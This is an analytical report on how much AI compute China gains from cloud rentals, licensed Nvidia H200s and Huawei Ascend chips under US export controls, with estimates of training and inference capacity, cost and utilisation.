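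Estimates of how much US compute China rents through the cloud vary widely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The top of that range mostly reflects how little is known, because the post calculates it by subtracting what American AI labs rent from the 16 million H100e that American cloud companies own. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, gives about 1 million H100e for 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

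The lower estimates fit better with estimates of China's total compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports a count of about 2.7 million H100e from shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western clouds. A separate estimate of what Chinese AI companies need for their work is 2.8 million, though its author admits to a lot of guessing. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies about 2 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025. Subtracting that from the 2.7 million count leaves around 0.7 million for Western clouds, if the two figures describe roughly the same date.

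If Chinese companies rent 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), rented and smuggled chips together come to 1.66 million H100e. Adding the rentals and Huawei's 2026 output to the 2 million H100e in China gives a total of nearly 3.9 million, so rented and smuggled chips make up about 43%. This share leaves out chips smuggled in 2026. It is consistent with Grunewald's estimate that the two sources probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. By contrast, Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 licensed H200s had entered the mainland by November.

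A new American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could reduce rentals sharply. BIS (2026) says its purpose is to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit equals about 758 H200s:

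12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The rule applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network, including any that switch to Chinese customers after receiving their chips. Renting on the present scale while staying below the limit everywhere isn't realistic, because it would mean spreading 1 million H100e over more than 1,300 unconnected sites. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

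Chinese labs reportedly expect delays. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, thinks the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had hoped to release GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, by the end of 2026, but one person familiar with the matter said the rule could push it into early 2027 or later. GLM-5.5 had already been held up before the rule came into force because American companies had made it harder to train on their models' outputs.

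The rental market also shows early signs of change. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting a B300 fell by 7% in November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. A fall this small could have other causes, but we would expect one if Chinese customers were starting to leave.

The new rule may move some of China's rented computing power to data centres in the United States instead of ending the rentals. Months before the rule appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent directly from American ones. A bill in Congress would give BIS clearer authority over such rentals, but it has not passed.

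Licensed H200s probably replace rented chips more than they replace smuggled chips or Ascends. The companies with the largest licences include Alibaba, which rents heavily abroad, and owning the chips can be much cheaper than renting them. IFP gives a median rate of about $4.00 an hour for on-demand H200s at the end of 2025, so the reported $27,000 price equals about nine months of rent. Servers, networking and electricity would lengthen that period, as would a discount on a long rental contract. Licensed chips that have to stay outside the mainland are even closer substitutes for chips rented abroad, since both do the same work from there.

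Under the remote-access rule, more of each H200 shipment counts as an addition, because a company that can no longer rent has no contract to give up when the chips arrive. But the rule also reduces the computing power China starts with. If it ended all 1 million H100e of rentals and Beijing then admitted every chip approved by May, China would have about as much computing power as it had before the rule.

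### American supply

Selling a licensed H200 to China can also mean one fewer chip for the United States. IFP's March 2026 study examines when this would happen, treating chips already in stock separately from new ones.

IFP found only weak evidence that American customers lose out when the chips come from stock. Nvidia's worldwide sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell. But H200s already in data centres were fully booked, and some American buyers might have wanted more at $27,000, although IFP's industry sources said a few could already get them for $17,000 to $19,000. Whether any American customer lost out depends on orders and prices that are not public, which IFP says BIS should ask for.

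Nvidia held enough H200s in late 2025 to cover everything it is known to have sold and to fill all its licences up to May, but it made about 250,000 more. Making new H200s uses three scarce inputs that are also needed for better chips.

The competition is most direct for memory. An H200 uses six eight-layer stacks of HBM3E, and Nvidia's B200 uses eight of the same stacks, so Nvidia can move them from one chip to the other without any change by its suppliers. All three major HBM makers had sold out their 2026 production, and Micron said it could meet only half to two thirds of its customers' demand for memory.

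For logic, the H200 and Blackwell chips use slightly different versions of TSMC's 4 nm process, while Nvidia's newer Rubin chips use 3 nm. TSMC says the 4 nm and 3 nm processes share 85–90% of their tools. It was converting older lines to 3 nm, where demand was about three times capacity, and making more H200s could delay that conversion. The effect would be slower than for memory because TSMC plans its production well ahead.

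Packaging was also sold out, at least until the middle of 2026. The H200 uses an older form of TSMC's packaging that Google's TPU v7 also needs, while Blackwell uses a newer form with partly different equipment. Amkor, an outside company, was reportedly packaging most of the H200s for China, which would have eased pressure on TSMC. The case for a direct loss is therefore weaker for packaging than for the other two, although IFP didn't know how much capacity Amkor had.

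IFP measures the loss through memory. Six stacks would supply three quarters of a B200, which does 4,500 TFLOPS at FP8:

0.75 × 4,500 ÷ 1,979 = 1.7

Each new H200 could therefore deprive American buyers of 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains. IFP calls this ratio a maximum because it assumes that memory makers can't increase supply at all. The ratio would also be lower if logic were the scarce input. A B200 has two logic dies, each about the size of the H200's single die, so a new H200 would displace half a B200, which has 1.1 times the H200's computing power.

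Nvidia's behaviour supports IFP's basic point. In March, while awaiting Beijing's approval, it reportedly switched H200 capacity to Rubin chips for American customers, though it soon announced it would restart H200 production. At IFP's maximum ratio, the 250,000 H200s Nvidia had already made used capacity that could have produced up to 187,500 B200s, or about 430,000 H100e. That is at least seven times what licensed H200s had added in mainland China by early November. Nvidia can still sell the unsold H200s to other customers, so the loss may not be permanent.

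### The net addition

The gain to China from licensed chips comes down to a short formula:

net addition = licensed chips in use × share that replaces no other computing power

No one has measured that share, so the following case uses assumed values. Suppose Beijing admits 200,000 H200s, the most it was reportedly considering in July, and Chinese companies put them all to use. None of them replace Ascends, because Huawei sells all it can make. Another 10% of their computing power replaces smuggled chips and 30% replaces rented ones, which leaves 60%:

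200,000 × 60% = 120,000 H100e

The H200s then add 14% to Huawei's median output for 2026, compared with 23% if they replaced nothing. If the remote-access rule had already ended the rentals, 90% of the H200s' compute would be a net addition, or 180,000 H100e. American buyers would lose almost no compute if Nvidia takes the 200,000 chips from stock that no American customer wants, but up to 340,000 H100e if it has to make them.

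## What the chips can do in training and inference

How much work a company gets out of its chips depends on how well its software keeps them busy. Engineers measure this as utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. A stock of chips then converts into the size of a training run:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

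### A training run on Alibaba's licence

By May 2026 the US had licensed 75,000 H200s for Alibaba. As an illustration, suppose the company received them all, trained one model in FP8 for 90 days and reached 35% utilisation:

75,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ operations

Alibaba's chips could do far more computation than DeepSeek probably needed to pre-train V4-Pro, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model it released in April 2026. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports that DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens. A common rule, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also uses, counts six operations per token for each parameter the model activates. Assuming V4-Pro activates 50 billion parameters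 per token, its pre-training took about 1 × 10²⁵ operations, a fortieth of what Alibaba's chips could do.

ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200s in August, enough for either company to repeat that run in about 16 days. A real project needs several times as much computing, because developers also run experiments, restart failed runs and train the model further afterwards. Still, each delivery is useful to a single Chinese lab, even though it is tiny compared with the number of chips licensed. DeepSeek has the equivalent of roughly 20,000 H100s, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*.

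The leading American labs publish less about their training runs, so their data centres are a better basis for comparison. IFP lists 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s in xAI's Colossus in June 2025, together equivalent to about 276,000 H200s. At the same utilisation, they could do 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, 3.7 times as many as Alibaba's chips. McGuire reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a factor of 3.7 is about 11 months of growth. If the trend has continued, the largest runs grew more than eightfold between June 2025 and December 2026. The chips under Alibaba's licence would therefore be enough to train a strong model, but not one of the largest.

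In McGuire's scenario of 3 million exported H200s, each of four companies gets 750,000 in 2026 and another 1,125,000 in 2027. One company's first 750,000 chips could do 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. McGuire thinks a company might put all its chips on one site because that makes training easiest. At IFP's figure of 10.2 kW for an eight-chip server, the 750,000 chips would need about 960 megawatts before cooling, compared with 96 megawatts for Alibaba's 75,000.

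The 35% utilisation is an assumption, and developers can achieve much less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady pre-training on Nvidia B300s, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Both are percentages of the chip's speed in BF16, a 16-bit format. IFP noted in December 2025 that developers still trained most models in 16-bit formats, which halve an H200's peak speed. At 21% utilisation in BF16, Alibaba's chips would do 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, less than a third of the original figure.

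### What equal training power costs

A buyer can make up for the H200's lower speed by installing more of them. IFP estimated that an H200 cluster would cost about 50% more than an equally fast B300 cluster. By the same method, an H200 cluster would cost about 60% more than an equally fast cluster of Nvidia's B200s, whose eight-chip servers match the B300's FP8 speed but rent for $35.40 an hour instead of $41.24. A cluster of A100s, an older generation that computes in FP16, would cost three times as much as an equally fast B300 cluster.

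These estimates assume that rental prices are proportional to purchase prices. If we instead use the $27,000 that Chinese buyers reportedly agreed to pay for an H200 and Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for a B300, the premium over the B300 rises to about 66%. Either way, a company with enough chips and electricity could train at American scale, but it would be expensive.

Chinese companies can't legally buy B300s, though, so the price of an Ascend matters more to them. IFP calculated that an H200 offers 16% more arithmetic and 32% more memory bandwidth per dollar than a 910C. Both figures imply that the H200 costs only about 14% more. By September 2026 the 910C's reported price was above 110,000 yuan, or $16,400, which makes the H200 about 65% more expensive. At those prices, the 910C offers 25% more arithmetic and 10% more bandwidth per dollar. The H200 is no longer the better value by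 rated performance, but it could still be in practice, depending on how much of the 910C's rated speed customers can use.

### Hopper chips since December 2025

Some of the evidence IFP gave for the H200's value is out of date. When IFP wrote, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and nobody was known to have trained a published model on Blackwells. The second point is no longer true, because the Beam model was pre-trained on B300s, which are Blackwell chips.

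At the end of 2025, Hoppers supplied just over a third of the computing power of installed Hoppers and Blackwells. If Nvidia adds the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects in 2026, and nobody retires older chips, the Hopper share will fall to about 11%. IFP's more cautious forecast that labs would keep using Hoppers for frontier training through 2026 can still be true with so small a share.

IFP and McGuire wrote that Huawei would have no chip to match the H200 until the last quarter of 2027. The first such chip, the Ascend 960DT, is now due in the first quarter of 2027, so the H200 may stay ahead of the best Chinese design for only a few more months, even if Huawei has trouble making many 960DTs.

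### Reading 37 gigabytes for every token

Memory bandwidth sets the limit in decode, as the first section explained, but many newer models read only some of their weights for each token. *MixServe* (2026), a paper on serving software, gives the numbers for DeepSeek-R1. It has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token. At one byte per parameter, the chip reads 37 GB, so:

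maximum tokens per second for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ 37 GB

The table also shows how long each chip would take to process an 8,000-token prompt at full arithmetic speed, counting two operations per active parameter. The 910C's entry assumes that it runs INT8 twice as fast as FP16.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Maximum decode speed | Time to read 8,000 tokens | Time to write 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
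| Nvidia H200 | 4.8 TB/s | 130 tokens/s | 0.3 s | 7.7 s |
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 TB/s | 108 tokens/s | 2.0 s | 9.3 s |
| Ascend 950DT | 4.0 TB/s | 108 tokens/s | 0.6 s | 9.3 s |
| Ascend 910C | 3.2 TB/s | 86 tokens/s | 0.4 s | 11.6 s |
| Ascend 950PR | 1.6 TB/s | 43 tokens/s | 0.6 s | 23 s |

The H20 takes almost seven times as long as the H200 to process the prompt, but only a fifth longer to generate the answer. The 950PR processes the prompt more than three times as fast as the H20, but generates the answer less than half as fast.

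No single chip in the table can hold all of DeepSeek-R1. Its 671 GB of weights need at least five H200s, so the speeds are each chip's share of a group's output. The ceilings also apply to one user at a time, and serving users together in a batch greatly raises total output. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, with weights divided into many "experts", only a few of which are used for each token. Two users' tokens mostly need different experts, so a small batch saves less reading of weights than it would in an ordinary model. Once the batch is large enough to need every expert, the server reads all 671 GB at each step, however many users it adds.

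An eight-chip H200 server, with 38.4 TB/s of total memory bandwidth, can do that 57 times a second. With 256 users, it could generate up to 14,700 tokens a second, or about 1,800 per chip, which is 14 times the single-user ceiling. Actual throughput is lower because the chips also have to exchange data and read each user's stored results.

Memory size also matters because those results have to be stored. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, which leaves 457 GB after loading R1. Eight H20s, or eight of the 96 GB version of the 950DT, have 768 GB, which leaves only 97 GB, so running R1 on them requires smaller batches or more chips. IFP cites an Nvidia result in which the H200 delivered up to twice the H100's output on Meta's Llama 2 70B, although the H200's bandwidth is only about 40% higher. The H100 had little memory left for users' data after loading the model.

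The 950PR that customers can buy is slower than the one in the table. TrendForce reports that Huawei's Atlas 350 card, built on this chip, has 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth, which lowers its decode ceiling to 38 tokens a second. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, the card does 1.56 PFLOPS at FP4, compared with 2 PFLOPS on the roadmap. If all 750,000 950PRs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate ran at the card's speed, they would supply about 296,000 H100e instead of 379,000, and Huawei's total would fall by 9%. Versions for larger systems may be faster.

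Huawei claims that the Atlas 350 has 2.8 times the performance of an H20. That is plausible for prefill and other work limited by arithmetic, but not for decode, which is limited by memory bandwidth. The H20 has 2.9 times the Atlas 350's memory bandwidth.

### Nvidia's 30-fold claim

Nvidia has advertised its Blackwell systems as 30 times as fast as the H200 in inference. IFP broke that factor into parts and argued that the comparison combined the best conditions for Blackwell with the worst for the H200. If the factor of 30 applied generally, H200s would be poor value for serving models, and exporting them would matter much less.

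Nvidia ran the Blackwell chips in FP4 and the H200s in FP8, which accounts for a factor of 2. The test also used a large mixture-of-experts model that had to answer each user very quickly, so many chips had to exchange data constantly. A GB200 rack links 72 chips over Nvidia's fastest network, but H200s normally come in groups of eight, and this accounts for another 3.5. IFP then divided by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper:

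30 ÷ (2 × 3.5 × 2.5) = 1.7

For slow responses, where Nvidia's results show the GB200's advantage falling from 30 to 5, IFP used 6 instead of 3.5. The result is 1.0, which means the H200 and GB200 offer equal value.

The 1.7 figure depends on linking many more than eight H200s over the fast network. Nvidia once marketed a 256-chip system that did this but no longer seems to sell it. IFP thought Chinese engineers might be able to build something similar. IFP's industry contacts expected Blackwells to deliver 2.5 to 5 times as much performance per dollar as H200s without such a system, on large mixture-of-experts models at normal commercial speeds, which they put at 70 to more than 200 tokens a second per user.

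The price adjustment also seems to favor the H200 too much. In IFP's rental prices for eight-chip servers, the B300 costs only 1.8 times as much as the H200, and the B200 1.6 times as much. Replacing the price ratio of 2.5 with 1.8 raises Blackwell's price-adjusted advantage from 1.7 to about 2.4. GB200 racks may cost more per chip than eight-chip servers, which would justify part of the difference.

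Newer tests suggest that the network matters for the models Chinese companies now use. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, measured V4-Pro on several Nvidia and AMD systems for SemiAnalysis. Just after the model's release, the 72-chip GB200 system delivered up to five times the output of B200s, which use the same generation of silicon but come in groups of eight, as H200s do. By June, software for the newer GB300 rack was also doing much of its arithmetic in 4 bits, so the factor of 2 that IFP removed for FP4 had become relevant. H200s remain useful for serving models, but near parity with Blackwell now looks like an optimistic estimate of their performance.

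### The 60% claim

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have published the test behind the claim that the 910C is 60% as good as the H100. The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* traces the claim to an article by the WeChat account AGIHunt, which said the 910C reached "up to" 60% of the H100's performance in inference. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* reported the figure without the "up to".

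The same report quotes "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin" as saying that Chinese chips are unreliable in long training runs, as does the AGIHunt article, according to TrendForce. But Hyperbolic (2024), an American company that rents out AI computing, identifies Jin as its co-founder and chief technology officer. The mistake makes the article a weak source, though it doesn't prove that the 60% figure is wrong. None of these reports gives the model, batch size or software used in the test.

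McGuire first says that the 910C performs 60% as well as the H100, and then that the H100 is 60% better. These figures nearly agree, because the second would make the 910C 62.5% as good. The larger problem is that McGuire uses the claim to compare the chips in training, but the original claim was about inference.

The 910C's specifications give it about 80% of the H100's arithmetic speed and 96% of its memory bandwidth. If it did deliver 60% of the H100's performance, it used its hardware about 75% as efficiently as the H100 if arithmetic speed was the limit, or 63% as efficiently if memory bandwidth was.

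Digital Citizen reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, told investors in July 2026 that four Huawei accelerators match one Nvidia GPU of the kind in GB200 and GB300 racks. According to Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, the remarks come from the leaked transcript of a private discussion of about four hours. This is better evidence than the AGIHunt article because Liang was speaking as a user of both companies' chips, but the four-to-one ratio is clearly rounded.

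If Liang meant the 910C, which has about a third of a Blackwell chip's speed, a ratio of four implies the same 75% efficiency. If Liang meant the 950DT, the ratio lies between the fivefold gap in FP8 speed and the twofold gap in bandwidth, so it implies no clear penalty beyond the difference in specifications.

### Training large models on Ascends

The best-known attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. According to reports in August 2025, DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run for its planned R2 model, even with Huawei engineers on site. Tom's Hardware lists the reported reasons as unstable performance, slow connections between chips, and gaps in CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascends for inference.

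By mid-2026 a Chinese team had used Ascends to post-train a much larger model. Post-training adapts a finished model and is shorter than the initial training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute updated all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro on 910Cs in a CloudMatrix 384 system. The team taught the model to turn business problems such as scheduling into mathematical ones, and its average score on four tests of this skill rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. Tom's Hardware, reporting what seems to be the same project, says the cluster had at least 1,000 chips. *SLAI T-Rex* includes many performance figures, which Tom's Hardware had criticised the announcement for omitting.

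With the standard open-source setup, utilisation was 11.67%. The team found that communication took up 52% of the chips' working time. Each of a 910C's two dies has only 64 GB of memory, so the team had to split the model into many pieces that constantly exchanged partial results. Combining results from chips that shared the same layers or training data took nearly half of the communication time, and passing work from one group of layers to the next took more than a third.

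The chips also handled V4-Pro's newer features badly. One step in training its "sparse attention", which picks out the relevant parts of a long text, took 17% of the computing time, but the chips spent more than nine-tenths of that moving data rather than doing arithmetic. On ordinary matrix multiplication, which Huawei's engineers have had years to optimise, the matrix units were busy at least 85% of the time. The hardware can therefore run close to its limit with suitable software, and much of the loss comes from operations that nobody had yet tuned for Ascends.

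The team changed how it divided the model, merged thousands of tiny operations and used an AI agent to rewrite the slowest ones. Utilisation rose to 34.22%. If that figure is measured against the 910C's 16-bit peak, each chip did about 270 TFLOPS of useful work, up from about 90.

A second, lower result comes from *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested training software from Huawei and Zhejiang University on 384 of the chips. A 505-billion-parameter model processed 421,000 tokens a second at 19.1% utilisation, or roughly 150 TFLOPS per chip. The run demonstrated speed at scale and did not produce a finished model. In smaller tests, the software cut the time per training step by 25–30% compared with two widely used alternatives, and the model learned almost identically over 1,000 steps.

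The Beam team reached only 21% utilisation on B300s, between the two Ascend results, so these figures don't show that Ascends always have lower utilisation than Nvidia chips. But the B300 is so much faster that 21% of its BF16 speed is about 470 TFLOPS, 1.7 times the best 910C result and three times the other Ascend result. The three teams also trained different models, which can affect utilisation as much as the chip does.

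It is still unclear whether a lab could pre-train a leading model on Ascends at a reasonable cost. Pre-training involves the same kind of calculation as the work in Shenzhen but runs on far more chips for far longer, and reliability was one of the problems that stopped the R2 run. Most Chinese developers still avoid the risk. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* finds that more than 40% of the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's model-sharing platform have no public information about training hardware, and that Nvidia dominates the rest in both countries. It also finds that Chinese developers increasingly use some Ascends alongside Nvidia chips.

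### Serving models on Ascends

Huawei has made more progress in inference. When DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, only Nvidia's software could run them well on the first day. Shan and colleagues report that Huawei's CANN could also run V4 on its release day, and that DeepSeek has served part of its official traffic on Ascends since then. AMD's software at first gave each user only one or two tokens a second.

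They also analysed a recording of V4-Flash, the smaller version of the model, running on early 950DTs. Huawei's software overlapped communication with arithmetic and kept the irregular planning work on the chip instead of sending it to the host computer. This suggests mature engineering, but it doesn't show how many tokens a 950DT delivers compared with an H200. In June, Shan and colleagues said they had Huawei performance figures and planned to publish a direct comparison.

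In an earlier comparison, engineers at Huawei and the Chinese startup SiliconFlow reported that a CloudMatrix 384 served DeepSeek-R1 better than systems with H100s or H800s, a version of the H100 made for China (relayed in Tom's Hardware, *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*). The result is plausible because a 910C has almost the same memory bandwidth as an H100 and its network connects many more chips. But Huawei was testing its own product, which it had tuned for that model.

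Chip comparisons like this can mislead because performance also depends on the software each chip runs. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. That difference is larger than the gap between an H200 and a 910C on any specification.

Customers seem to find Huawei's newest software easier to use. Earlier Ascend chips needed programs written in a style very different from CUDA's, but Epoch AI notes that the 950 adds hardware for CUDA's style. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA* quotes a Reuters report that Chinese technology companies planned to use the 950PR more widely because it was more compatible with CUDA and responded faster. Epoch AI still considers Huawei's CANN software years behind CUDA and says that Chinese labs choose Nvidia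 chips when they can get them.

### Systems of 384 and 8,192 chips

Besides its higher arithmetic speed, a CloudMatrix 384 has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of a GB200 NVL72, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). It also uses 4.1 times as much power, or 2.5 times as much per unit of arithmetic speed. Part of the extra power goes to the network, which has switches filling four of the system's 16 racks and uses 6,912 optical transceivers where Nvidia uses copper cables.

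They didn't think the extra power would hold China back, because the country has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. The 910C's power disadvantage is smaller against the H200 than against Blackwell. If the chips in an NVL72 draw as much power as those in IFP's eight-chip B200 servers, the rack uses about 130 kW and a CloudMatrix about 530 kW. That is 1.4 kW per 910C, compared with 1.3 kW per H200. Because the 910C is also slower on paper, it needs about a third more power than the H200 for the same arithmetic speed.

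The larger Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, connects 8,192 Ascend 950s. It can do 8.2 million TFLOPS at FP8, about as much as 4,100 H200s. Its network differs from the CloudMatrix's, which lets every chip send data to any other at full speed. According to Epoch AI, each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight groups. Data that crosses the whole system has to share the connections in between, so software must keep most traffic local.

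This arrangement may suit mixture-of-experts models, which can spread their experts over many chips and mostly send very short messages between them. But Huawei hasn't published network measurements that would show how well distant chips communicate, and Epoch AI thinks there is too little evidence from real workloads to assume that larger systems make up for slower chips.

Power use is also hard to estimate. At the 600 watts that TrendForce reports for an Atlas 350 card, the SuperPoD's 8,192 chips would draw 4.9 megawatts, not counting the network, processors and cooling. About 4,100 H200s in complete servers would draw 5.3 megawatts. The complete SuperPoD probably draws more than those servers, particularly if it uses 950DTs with faster memory.

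At first, supply will limit how much these systems matter. If every 950DT in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate went into SuperPoDs, Huawei could fill 39 of them.

### Ascend output after a discount

Allowing for utilisation changes the comparison between H200s and Ascends. The table below divides each reported 910C utilisation by the 35% assumed earlier for the H200, except for the 60% claim, where it uses the 75% relative efficiency worked out above. It then multiplies Huawei's whole estimated 2026 output of 880,000 H100e by the result. The last two columns compare this adjusted output with the 879,868 approved chips, counted as H200s, and with 60,000 chips, the upper estimate of deliveries.

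| Basis for the discount | Efficiency relative to the H200 | Huawei's output in working H200s | Approved chips ÷ Huawei | Delivered chips ÷ Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications only | 100% | 880,000 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| *SLAI T-Rex* after tuning | 98% | 860,000 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Reported 60% of an H100 | 75% | 660,000 | 1.3 | 0.09 |
| Sun and colleagues | 55% | 480,000 | 1.8 | 0.13 |
| *SLAI T-Rex* before tuning | 33% | 290,000 | 3.0 | 0.20 |

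Discounting Huawei's chips by a quarter to a half seems reasonable for most users, since few have a team that can spend months rewriting Huawei's software. With that discount, the approved Nvidia chips are worth 1.3 to 2 times Huawei's output instead of about the same amount. The delivered chips are still only a fifth of Huawei's total, even under the harshest discount in the table. The H200 baseline is uncertain too. If H200 users reached only the Beam model's 21%, the result from Sun and colleagues would imply an efficiency of 91%, and almost no discount.

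For training alone, the gap is wider. Shan and colleagues say that "PR" in 950PR stands for prefill and recommendation, and "DT" in 950DT stands for decode and training. If customers use the 950PRs only for inference, the 910Cs and 950DTs leave Huawei with about 500,000 H100e for training. At 55–98% efficiency, they would match 275,000 to 490,000 H200s. The approved chips would then add 1.8 to 3.2 times as much training power as Huawei's chips, and the 30,000 to 60,000 delivered chips would add 6–22% as much. Training in FP8, which the 910C doesn't support, would widen the gap further.

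Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output is equivalent to 1.15 million H100s in inference. If the 60% claim is correct and the newer chips lose the same share of performance as the 910C, the estimate falls to about 720,000. The approved chips would provide about 1.7 times that amount.

Better software can shrink the discount without any new chips. The tuning in Shenzhen let 1,000 910Cs do as much work on V4-Pro as about 2,900 had before. If the improvements also work for other models, Huawei's customers could gain more from them than from the next year or two of Chinese memory production. But Shan and colleagues found that software updates alone also raised the output of Nvidia's B200s by about 1.7 times in the six weeks after V4's release, so the Ascend chips' efficiency has to rise faster than that to catch up.
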